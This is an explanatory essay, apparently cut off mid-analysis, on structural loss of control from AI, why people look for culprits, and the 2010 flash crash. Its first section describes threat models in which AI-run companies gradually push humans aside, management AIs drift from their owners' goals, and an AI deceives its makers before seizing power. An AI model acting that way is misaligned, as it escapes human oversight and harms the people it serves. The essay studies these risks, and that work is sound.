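# Blaming culprits for a structural loss of control

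## How can people lose control when nobody takes it?

In a structural loss of control, humans lose influence because of how companies, governments, consumers or AI systems interact, although none of them intends it. Researchers who study the dangers of AI have written about the idea since the late 2010s, mostly to distinguish it from two more familiar fears. One is that an AI system with its own goals seizes power, perhaps after deceiving its makers for a time. The other is that a small group of people uses AI to seize power, as in a coup where machines carry out orders that soldiers might refuse. A seizure of power has a culprit, human or machine, but when people lose influence through competition, an investigator may find only thousands of people who each made a sensible business decision.

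### Accident, misuse and structure

In the 2010s, analysts mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person does harm with the technology, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both labels direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. Policy then focuses on that step too, through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment of guilty individuals. They proposed a third perspective, structure, meaning the environment and incentives under which everyone makes decisions.

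Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the misuse and accident perspectives from the structural one by asking how much the risk would have dropped if one agent had behaved differently, for example if a malicious user had lost interest or an engineer had taken more care. If it would have dropped a good deal, the misuse or accident perspective fits. The structural perspective starts from the assumption that in many situations the risk would have stayed about the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

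Their best example is a self-driving Uber car that struck and killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

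The example also shows that the categories are untidy, since somebody did switch off that brake. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that a category of risks with "especially important" structural causes has vague boundaries. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people do assign blame for product accidents, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. But the Uber case shows that a cause can be structural even when some of the people involved are at fault.

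### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells the story of a structural loss of control, from the first invention to human extinction. "Multipolar" means many powerful actors exist side by side. The main version of the story follows.

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies turn it into "management assistant" software.
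2. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly. Companies that hold back from automating their decisions fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.
3. The most automated companies, in materials, construction, property and utilities, begin to trade mainly with one another. This is the "production web", and it can run without input from outside. One member builds software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced their human workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.
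4. Banks run by people are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or merely appease it. Goods are plentiful and very cheap, so nobody can make a legal case for harm.
6. People finally agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the facilities are well defended and supply everyone's basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run down.

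A prosecutor would find nothing to charge in the first three steps. Researchers publish, vendors sell, managers delegate work that they have the authority to delegate, and employees accept a pension. The switch of currency in step 4 might breach a reporting rule, but Critch wrote another version without it. In that version, the companies stay with banks that have automated themselves, and governments demand detailed reports on spending and its benefit to society. Some countries then loosen their rules, as they are legally free to do, to attract the web's business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose significance. In step 5 the obstacle is competition law's consumer welfare standard, which tests for harm to consumers, because these consumers are better off than ever. Serious harm that any court would recognise does not occur until step 6, and by then no court could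 enforce a judgment.

Some versions do include acts that could be prosecuted. In the fastest one, self-running software organisations give homeowners cars and yachts to keep them from backing regulation, and armed drones visit heads of state. The argument requires only that the outcome does not depend on which participant takes which step, so it holds even if some participants are guilty.

Critch calls a process "robust" and "agent-agnostic" if it tends to reach the same outcome despite disturbances and regardless of who leads it. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people lead at different moments. In the economy, competitive pressure to produce acts as the control loop because it favours faster producers over slower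 ones, whoever they are. So the outcome is the same if software replaces engineers before managers.

From this he infers that fixing or shutting down a particular AI system or company will not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the structure, just as it can be easier to persuade a whole group not to go to a restaurant than to persuade one member. He considers it equally true that many agents each played a significant part, so he wants AI systems and companies to have strong preferences against pushing humans aside, and he also wants less competitive pressure on all of them. The restaurant example clarifies the idea but is not evidence about markets. Whether an economy carries on after losing a member, as a group of walkers does, is an empirical question.

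### Gradual disempowerment

The production web story is mostly about companies, with little about culture or the state. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a more general mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people keep large social systems on their side in two ways. People exert explicit influence when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have implicit influence, because economies, cultures and states have always needed human labour and thought and so could not neglect people altogether. This implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that can replace people in most roles would weaken both kinds of influence.

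Labour receives about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People earn money as workers and then influence what gets produced by what they buy. If machines do the work, most people stop earning wages and have less influence as customers. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose to companies that give it up. Workers and employers also stop investing in skills that they expect AI to take over, which speeds up the replacement. Total output may rise meanwhile and hide the change.

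Cultural beliefs and practices have so far needed human hosts, so those that ruined their hosts tended to disappear with them. This limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. The limit weakens once AI systems write, select and pass on much of culture. People contribute to this shift for ordinary reasons, for instance because an AI companion offers patience and affection that they cannot easily find elsewhere.

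States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. If machines also replaced its police and soldiers, it would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. Elections could continue but have less influence over what the government does.

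According to the paper, these systems may not keep one another in check, because fixing a problem in one can shift the burden to another. For example, if the state distributes the wealth that AI creates, it relieves poverty but also gains economic leverage over citizens, who used to have some leverage over the state.

Most of the steps by which people could lose control to AI are permitted, and many are praiseworthy. An employer cuts costs, a minister buys a better administrative system, a lonely person talks to a chatbot. Kulveit and colleagues write that the loss of control requires no deliberate scheme or power grab by AI systems, and that it can occur while every system follows its local instructions. They mention worse conduct, such as the tobacco industry's long campaign to sway governments and public opinion, but the process they describe does not depend on it. They argue from incentives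 and historical comparison, and they call for new measurements to find out whether the process is under way, including AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

### Is a faulty machine to blame after all?

Several researchers who replied to Critch's post thought he had misdescribed his own story. Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the management assistants were simply misaligned, meaning they did not pursue their owners' goals. Paul Christiano agreed, and argued that a company whose AI really served its shareholders would also automate, join the web and produce as efficiently as its rivals. It would then spend the proceeds on what shareholders want, including food and air. He asked why a loyal automated chief executive would not tell the board if disaster approached.

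Christiano also doubted that competition is strong enough to force the outcome, because keeping humans alive and comfortable costs little. He estimated that if the average owner reinvests 99% of income and a more humane owner reinvests 95%, the humane owner's share of the economy will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the saving rate, the loss is closer to a third (10,000 raised to the power 0.95/0.99 − 1 is about 0.69). According to another reply, a handful of major powers could force a halt if honest AI advisers warned them in time.

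Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. He imagined an automated chief executive that at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. Because the meetings slow the company down, the board tells the system to go ahead without them. The system warns that its decisions will fit the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every board would like all the others to stop doing the same, but they fail to reach an agreement. Christiano still disagreed. To him, a system that keeps its owner content today while drifting away from what the owner really wants is a textbook case of misalignment. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, Christiano (2021) described his own scenario as similar in many ways to Critch's, but the two disagreed about what to call the cause and where to intervene.

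Christiano's view of the ending seems more plausible, since it is hard to see how machines that served their shareholders at all well would let those shareholders suffocate. Critch is more convincing on the middle of the story, where boards give up oversight piece by piece because their rivals do, which is enough for a structural loss of control. Even if Christiano's objection is right, there is no single culprit. If every company runs a slightly misaligned system, withdrawing one leaves the rest in place, so the remedy is a standard that all of them have to meet. The exception would be an economy in which most companies used the same supplier's model.

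Other doubts concern how society would behave. One reviewer admired Critch's post enough to assign it to every researcher he mentored, but found its assumption of efficiency unconvincing because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can rebel. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, August 2026) makes a broader case, with the work of Kulveit and colleagues as one of its two main targets. Jedlička argues that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back, so society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if technology alone determined events. In his view, they lack worked-out social mechanisms for how people mobilise and others mobilise against them, how early choices lock in, and how countries adopt AI at different speeds.

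This is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. But they give no reason to think that this influence would always beat strikes, bans and angry voters, so the scenario is better read as describing a pressure than as a forecast. People can also resist the wrong thing. Jedlička himself stresses that people act on their interpretation of a situation, as when customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and so make it fail. A public that mistakes a structural loss of control for a plot will direct its resistance at the supposed plotters.

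### Culprit-focused and structural responses

A culprit-focused response removes, punishes or sanctions a particular person, company, country or AI model. Its three main forms are prosecution of a person or company, shutdown of an AI model by its developer or a regulator, and government sanctions that cut a company or country off from trade, finance or technology. A structural response changes the rules, incentives or connections that affect all participants, for example by setting a safety standard that binds every company in a market.

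Responses that target culprits may fail against a structural loss of control because others take over the removed participant's role and the same pattern returns. How much this happens depends on substitutability, the share of the removed participant's activity that others can take over. Suppose a court closes a company that carries out 20% of the automated activity in a market. If rivals can take over 90% of its business, total automated activity falls by only 2%. If they can take over 25%, it falls by 15%. Critch's argument implies that substitutability will be high wherever competition drives the process. It could be low where the culprit held something that others cannot copy. Punishment might also frighten the remaining participants into behaving differently, which this calculation leaves out.

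## Why do people look for a plot behind a systemic failure?

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper used the term "conspiracy theory of society" for the habit of explaining social events by looking for whoever wanted them. People who think this way believe they have explained a war or a shortage once they have found a group that stood to gain from it and planned it. Popper regarded the idea as a secular version of the old religious belief that the intrigues of Homer's gods decided what happened at Troy.

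### Popper's argument and Pigden's reply

Popper accepted that people conspire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories*, he thought that few conspiracies succeed, because few things turn out exactly as anyone intended, and that social science should explain the unforeseen consequences of deliberate acts. Big Think retells his example of house prices. Someone who wants to buy a house doesn't want to push prices up, but does so by adding to demand. A person who didn't know how demand affects prices might suspect that somebody had rigged the market. Similarly, none of the boards in Critch's production web wanted the outcome.

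The philosopher Charles Pigden argued in *Popper Revisited, or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?* (1995) that Popper had refuted a theory nobody holds. The theory implies that a plot lies behind every social event, that plotting is enough to cause an event whatever means the plotters have, and that events turn out as the plotters planned. Even politicians who see plots everywhere don't believe the last part, because they try to foil the plots. Pigden defined a conspiracy as a group's secret plan to influence events partly by covert action, and made the more modest claim that conspiracies are often among the causes of what happens. Every coup requires one, and some coups succeed. In 1688 English noblemen secretly invited William of Orange to invade, and leading officers of James II arranged in advance to desert him.

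In a 1948 lecture, Popper made the stronger claim that conspiracies are infrequent and that society would face fundamentally the same problems without them. This resembles Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risks, except that their test concerns a single agent rather than plotters. Pigden replied that Popper gave no argument for the claim and that even failed plots can have enormous effects. His example is the attempt by old-guard Communists to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, which led to the dissolution of the Soviet state. But the Soviet Union was already in trouble, so it is hard to know how much the plotters changed.

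Pigden's most useful example concerns George II of Britain. When he came to the throne, the king hesitated publicly over who would be his chief minister. Rival factions in parliament competed for his favour by raising his official income, the Civil List, far above what any earlier king had received. Pigden offers three explanations:

1. Someone close to the king, probably the queen, planned the delay in order to get the money.
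2. The king really was undecided, and someone who saw the advantage advised him to keep quiet for longer.
3. The king took a long time to make up his mind and was lucky.

The size of the king's income fits all three explanations equally well. To choose among them, a historian would need memoranda or testimony from courtiers about what they overheard. Likewise, an AI company's profit when a regulator falls behind doesn't show whether the company worked to weaken the regulator, noticed the weakness and used it, or benefited without doing either.

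Pigden is right that calling an accusation a conspiracy theory isn't enough to dismiss it. The part of Popper's argument that still holds is that we shouldn't infer that people planned an event from the fact that they benefited from it. This matters for a structural loss of control because somebody almost always gains from one, at least for a while, so an investigator who starts by asking who gained will find suspects even if nobody planned it.

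### Do people assume intent?

Some psychologists believe that people see intent first and consider accidents only afterwards. Rosset (2008), in *It's No Accident*, showed volunteers sentences about actions that could be deliberate or accidental, such as "He set the house on fire", and asked which was more likely. Half of them had 2.4 seconds to answer, and the rest had 5. The hurried group judged significantly more of the actions to be deliberate. In a second study, participants who described such actions in their own words tended to treat them as deliberate, even when the example was breaking a vase. A third study tested memory, and its results suggested that people think harder when they decide that something was an accident. Rosset concluded that adults need time and effort to override a default assumption of intent.

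Later results are mixed. *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones* (Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow, 2012) found no effect of time pressure, and its participants recognised accidents faster and more consistently than deliberate acts. In a doctoral thesis, Eisenkoeck (2019) objected that the sample was too small and repeated the test online with 294 people. The 22 most relevant sentences described things people usually do by accident. Hurried participants judged 32.3% of these to be deliberate, compared with 26.8% for the others. The difference is about one sentence in 22, and even the hurried group judged about two thirds of the actions to be accidental.

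The gap may also have other causes. Eisenkoeck had to exclude more people from the hurried group because they missed too many questions, and those who remained may have been unusually ready to jump to conclusions. English speakers also tend to add words like "by mistake" when they describe an accident, so a sentence without them may seem to describe a deliberate act. When Eisenkoeck gave people digits to remember, which should also have made it harder to override a default, they did not see more intent. If the bias exists, it is small and probably cannot explain why a country spends years looking for a culprit.

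The tendency to see intent may still matter more for some people than for others. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) found in two studies that people who read intent into ambiguous events were also more likely to believe conspiracy theories. According to *The Ant and the Grasshopper* (2024), not every study finds this link, but some find that believers are more likely to attribute intentions to things that are not human. This could matter when an AI system does harm, because people can easily mistake software that converses fluently for something with plans. All these findings are correlations, so they do not show that seeing intent makes people believe in plots.

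### Side effects and large effects

The philosopher Joshua Knobe found a stronger effect in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), which asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a new programme. The chairman hears that it will raise profits and harm the environment, and he answers that he does not care about the environment and only wants the profit. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. Others read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% of them said he helped it intentionally.

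A second experiment, with 42 people, replaced the chairman with an army lieutenant who orders a squad up a hill. He cares only about taking the hill, but knows the order will move the soldiers either into or out of the line of fire. When the order put them in danger, 77% of participants said he did this intentionally, compared with 30% when it took them to safety. Across both experiments, participants gave an average of 4.8 points of blame for harm, on a scale from 0 to 6, but only 1.4 points of praise for help. Those who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to see intent. Knobe suggested that people may see intent because they are ready to blame.

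Knobe's effect has the best replication record of those in this section. Researchers have found it with other methods, in other cultures and among preschool children, but they disagree about what it means. Participants who had to answer yes or no may have said the chairman acted intentionally because a "no" would have sounded like an excuse for him. If so, the experiment shows more about how people express blame than about what they believe about his state of mind.

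On either reading, the result helps explain why a structural failure can look like a plot. The people who take part in one often resemble the chairman in going ahead despite a warning. The boards Critch describes, for example, give up oversight even though their own AI systems warn them against it. Once the harm is serious, observers may say the boards caused it on purpose. But Knobe's chairman could have prevented all the harm by saying no, whereas one board's refusal would have prevented very little. The experiments did not test how people judge someone whose refusal would make so little difference.

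People may also expect a large event to have a large cause. In *A Major Event Has a Major Cause* (Leman and Cinnirella, 2007), 64 people each read one of four versions of a story about an attack on a fictional president and rated the likelihood of several statements about it. They were more inclined to believe in a conspiracy when the president died than when the consequences were minor. The sample was small, about 16 readers per version if evenly divided, but McCauley and Jacques had reported a similar pattern in 1979.

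Inferring a plot from the severity of the harm can be reasonable. Suppose that groups carry out 20 of every 100 attacks on presidents and succeed half the time, while lone attackers carry out the other 80 and succeed a quarter of the time. Groups then kill 10 presidents and lone attackers kill 20. A plot lies behind a third of the deaths but only a fifth of the attacks, so a death is some evidence of a plot. The reasoning fails for a bank run or a market crash, because the size of the damage depends mostly on how the participants are connected. For example, thousands of depositors who have never met can ruin a bank in a day.

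### Scapegoats and enemies

People may also blame others too heavily to reduce their own guilt or regain a sense of control, as Rothschild, Landau and colleagues proposed in *A Dual-Motive Model of Scapegoating* (2012). They told some participants that environmental destruction resulted from the participants' own behaviour, and told others that its causes were unknown. Both descriptions made people blame a scapegoat more. Guilt accounted for the effect of the first description, and a reduced sense of control accounted for the effect of the second. In a further experiment, letting people affirm their moral worth or their control over their lives changed how much they blamed the scapegoat, depending on which of the two the description had threatened.

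After a structural loss of control, people would want to blame a powerful villain, both to relieve their guilt and to explain what happened. Most would have contributed a little, by using cheaper automated services or by letting software do part of their job, and few would understand how these choices added up.

Sullivan, Landau and Rothschild had already studied the second motive in *An Existential Function of Enemyship* (2010). In one of their four studies, weakening participants' sense of control over outside dangers strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. In another, people were especially likely to believe that an enemy influenced their lives when society seemed disordered. The last study found that when people's control was threatened, thinking about an enemy of uncertain power could make them feel safer. People can watch and oppose an enemy, which is harder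 to do with a hazard that nobody caused and that could come from anywhere.

The idea that frightened people invent enemies is less certain than these findings suggest. Stojanov and Halberstadt (2020) combined the results of many experiments in *Does Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Beliefs?* and found little evidence overall that a loss of control makes people believe in conspiracies, although an effect was more likely for specific theories than for a general suspicion of plots.

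### Stories about one person

News reports also influence where people place the blame. In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar showed viewers television news that covered an issue either through a single case, such as one poor family, or through general trends and policies. For poverty, viewers of the single cases were more likely to hold poor people responsible, while viewers of the general reports more often held society or the government responsible. The effect varied by issue, and the style of report made little difference for unemployment.

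Iyengar's results suggest how a structural cause can go unnoticed without anyone hiding it, though they do not explain belief in conspiracies, because his viewers were not looking for plotters. A reporter can film a defendant outside a court but not competitive pressure among several hundred companies. A report on a single AI incident can likewise focus on a named model, the company that built it and perhaps an employee who ignored an alarm.

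When a person and a machine both make mistakes, people may blame the person more. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) found this when they asked people about hypothetical crashes in which a human driver and an automated system shared control of a car (*Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*). Blaming either the driver or the system would not lead an investigator to the competitive pressure behind the fatal Uber crash of 2018.

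### Why officials prefer a suspect

These experiments differ greatly from the conditions in which governments act. The participants mostly read a few lines about strangers and answered alone, with nothing at stake. A government in a crisis has investigators, lawyers and political opponents, and it may spend years on a case. Its procedures might correct a hasty first impression, or that impression might determine which cases it opens. Laboratory experiments cannot show which happens more often, because researchers cannot give one government a market collapse with an obvious suspect and another the same collapse without one.

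Officials also have reasons to pursue a suspect apart from psychological bias. A minister can announce an investigation within days, and the public may later see an arrest and perhaps a conviction. Repairing a system may require new legislation and the cooperation of companies that would bear the cost. Even if the repair works, voters rarely reward anyone for a crisis that didn't happen. A minister who expects to leave office in two years gains little from a reform that takes five. A regulator that missed the warning signs also benefits when the blame falls on an outside suspect.

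Governments do not always behave as this argument from incentives predicts. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators introduced new trading halts within weeks, but prosecutors did not charge a trader until 2015. Reform can come first when a regulator already has the necessary powers and the exchanges want the change.

Officials sometimes have the opposite incentive, to dismiss talk of a plot, when the suspects are their colleagues or allies. Pigden recalls the trial over *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former British intelligence officer. A lawyer suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, the head of the British civil service, that the government had secretly agreed to let a friendly author publish an earlier book about the security service. Armstrong called this "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and denied it. Pigden thinks the lawyer was probably right. An AI company under investigation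 could similarly blame structural causes by arguing that competition left it no choice, but a court would still have to examine what the company knew and did.

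## Did the trader convicted after the 2010 flash crash cause it?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. The fall briefly erased almost $1 trillion of share value, and no news explained it. Regulators first traced it to a large automated sale by a mutual fund. In 2015, the US government charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in suburban London, and alleged that he had contributed to the crash. According to Fortune (2016), many people marvelled that one man could have done this from a house near Heathrow Airport.

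The crash began in the market for futures, contracts that fix a price now for a later purchase. The E-mini is a future that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and one contract was worth about $55,000 that day. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall in it. A trader can post an order at a chosen price and wait, or accept an order someone else has posted. The waiting orders make up the order book, and a market is liquid when the book holds enough of them for people to trade large amounts without moving the price much.

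### Half an hour on 6 May

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated the crash. The timeline below follows their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). High-frequency traders are firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly and rarely hold large positions for long.

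| New York time | What happened | Prices and volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Traders worried about a Greek default | Buy orders for E-minis stood at nearly $6 billion |
| 2:30 p.m. | Selling had continued since midday | The Dow was down about 2.5%, and buy orders for E-minis had shrunk to $2.65 billion |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund began an automated sale | 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
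| 2:41–2:44 | High-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the 3,300 contracts they had accumulated | The E-mini fell about 3%, and these firms traded nearly 140,000 contracts, a third of the total |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth | They traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and buy orders shrank to $58 million |
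| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds | The E-mini had reached its low of 1,056 |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed | The price steadied and soon began to rise |
| 3:00 | Most shares were back near their earlier prices | The main indices closed about 3% down |

According to slides that the SEC and CFTC (2010) presented later that month, the S&P 500 was already down 4.35% at 2:40. It reached its low a few minutes later, down 8.58%, so about half of the loss came before the sudden plunge.

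The fall spread to shares through arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many firms' automated systems then stopped trading, as designed, because prices had moved so sharply. Some firms feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about, and a significant number withdrew completely. For some shares, the only offers left were placeholder quotes of a cent or $100,000 that nobody had expected to use. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*). After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level.

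### The fund's sale

The regulators did not name the fund, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a Kansas company that wanted to protect its shareholdings against further losses. Each minute, its algorithm aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. This rule works if heavy trading means there are many buyers. On 6 May, much of the trading consisted of high-frequency firms selling to one another, and the algorithm responded by selling faster. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If the firms then pass the same contracts around until volume reaches 40,000, it sells 3,600, even though no investor wants to buy more.

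The same fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with algorithms that took account of price, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts, compared with 20 minutes for the same number on 6 May.

Some readers thought the report had identified a culprit. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), a blog post that reprinted the report's summary, called the sale "the culprit" and asked what would stop a hostile country from spending $10 billion to disrupt the markets. But Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there "was no one culprit", and pointed to the bad news from Europe and the shortage of buyers before the sale.

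Waddell & Reed said that it was one of possibly 250 investors in the E-mini that day and had not intended to disrupt anything, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Its 75,000 contracts were about 1.3% of the 5.7 million traded, which understates the sale's importance because most of those trades were between people who bought and sold again the same day. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts, including 35,000 sold by the fund, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. If the fund had stayed out and everyone else had traded exactly as they did, there would have been slightly more buying than selling. However, some of the buyers came only because the price had dropped.

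The fund's later trading weakens the case against it. Between about 2:45 and 2:51, it used the same algorithm to sell its remaining 40,000 contracts, faster than before, while prices were rising. Buyers had returned by then, and the selling did no visible damage. Analysts also disagree about how aggressively the fund sold. The data company Nanex argued that it only posted orders and waited for buyers, whereas the economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that half of its orders were market orders, which accept the best price available.

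In *The Microstructure of the 'Flash Crash'*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) examined why buyers had become scarce. Firms that stand ready to buy and sell lose money when the people trading with them know something they do not, such as that a large sale is under way. The paper calls such order flow "toxic". To estimate toxicity, the researchers divided trading into blocks of equal volume and measured how one-sided each block was. If sellers initiate the trades for 700 contracts in a block of 1,000 and buyers initiate the trades for the other 300, the imbalance is (700 − 300)/1,000, or 0.4. Their measure, VPIN, averages this figure over many blocks. They found that it rose in the hours and days before the crash, and they suggested that the crash might not have happened if the firms providing liquidity had stayed in the market.

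Other economists doubt the measure. Andersen and Bondarenko, in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, found that it predicted short-term volatility poorly and reached its record high only after the crash. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a paper with the same main title, that their critics had attacked a method they did not advocate. VPIN may well be a poor warning signal, but the regulators' own figures support the broader account of liquidity draining away, since more than half of the buy orders for E-minis had disappeared before the fund sold its first contract.

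### What the high-frequency traders did

The firms that passed contracts back and forth were also obvious suspects. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined them using confidential records that identify the accounts behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May. All four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors, and the regulators' report drew on an early version of their paper, so the paper and the report are not independent.

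More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days. Kirilenko and his co-authors selected those that had bought and sold throughout the first three days while holding little at any time, and classed the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders. These 16 together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors sold about 30,000 more contracts than other investors bought, far more than either group was prepared to hold.

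The paper then compares second-by-second changes in the traders' holdings with changes in price. For the high-frequency traders, the relationship during the price collapse was not significantly different from that on the three days before. It did change for the market makers, some of whom did not trade at all on 6 May.

The fast traders may still have done harm. On the three ordinary days, they sold 34% of the contracts for which the seller accepted a waiting buyer's price, but 55% of the last 100 such contracts before the best available bid dropped. They were quick enough to sell to the last buyers at the old price, and slower traders got the new, lower one. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded, in a draft first circulated in 2010 and revised in 2014, that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding to trade immediately, ahead of others.

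These 16 firms traded on Thursday 6 May in much the same way as they had on the previous three days, so an investigator looking for unusual conduct would have found little. Their methods became dangerous when a large seller arrived and buyers were few. Even a regulator who considered the methods unfair would have had no reason to single out one firm.

However, the records cover completed trades but leave out cancelled orders, so they could not reveal someone who placed orders with no intention of trading.

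### Sarao's orders and the case against him

Sarao placed such orders on a large scale. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program put four to six exceptionally large sell orders into the E-mini order book at successive prices. The lowest was at least three or four price steps above the best offer. The program moved the orders as the market moved, so buyers hardly ever reached them. Other traders saw what looked like many sellers and might lower their own prices, and Sarao could profit from the change. For example, a trader who sells 100 contracts and buys them back two price steps lower makes $2,500, since each step is worth $12.50 per contract.

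On the day of the crash, Sarao ran the program for more than four hours and 25 minutes. It modified its orders over 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and just over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book. He earned nearly a million dollars that day, according to The London Economic.

British police arrested the trader, Sarao, in April 2015. He faced 22 criminal counts with a combined maximum sentence of 380 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). The government's claim about the crash was more cautious than most headlines. Aitan Goelman, the CFTC's head of enforcement, said Sarao was "at least significantly responsible for the order imbalance", which was one of the conditions that led to the crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash"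 Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) treated this as a new explanation from regulators who had given a different one in 2010.

Sarao was almost certainly guilty of spoofing. In November 2016 he pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. In a parallel civil case, he agreed to an order that required him to pay more than $38 million and permanently banned him from trading in the markets the CFTC oversees. The order's findings of spoofing begin on 16 July 2011, when a federal ban on the practice took effect. Its finding for 6 May 2010, the day of the crash, was instead price manipulation, based on the same kind of trading orders.

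A judge in Chicago sentenced the trader in January 2020 to a year of home detention, with no prison time beyond the four months he had already spent in a London jail. Prosecutors had asked for leniency because of his "extraordinary cooperation", and they accepted that greed had not motivated him. He had taught investigators how to recognise cheating in an order book. According to BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*, the government reprogrammed its detection software with his help, and prosecutors went on to charge more than a dozen people with spoofing, including some from high-frequency firms.

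Sarao also added to the imbalance between sell and buy orders. He admitted this, and the order book is consistent with his admission, although no trial tested it. Aldrich and colleagues found that in the hour before the crash, there were far more sell orders than buy orders at prices some distance from the current one, where Sarao's program operated, but the two sides were roughly even nearer the current price. They also found similar imbalances on several days in late April and early May, and none of those days ended in a crash.

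### Would the crash have happened without Sarao?

Answering this question requires an estimate of how much sell orders like his move prices; knowing his guilt and his share of the sell orders is not enough. Economist Eric Aldrich, law professor and former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest, and astronomer Gregory Laughlin tried to provide that estimate. They obtained every change to the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond, for 6 May and other days.

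Their basic test was a regression, a statistical estimate of how one quantity varies with another:

r(t) = β₀ + β₁ d(t−1) + ε(t)

Here r is the percentage change in price over five seconds, d is the number of sell orders minus the number of buy orders in the previous five seconds, and ε is the part of r that the equation does not explain. They estimated β₁ from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao's program typically added 2,400 contracts, spread over the fourth to seventh price levels. In the regression, an addition of this size was associated with a price fall of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), or about seven cents on a contract worth $55,000. In the minutes before the pause, the E-mini fell by about 500 basis points, roughly 37,000 times as much.

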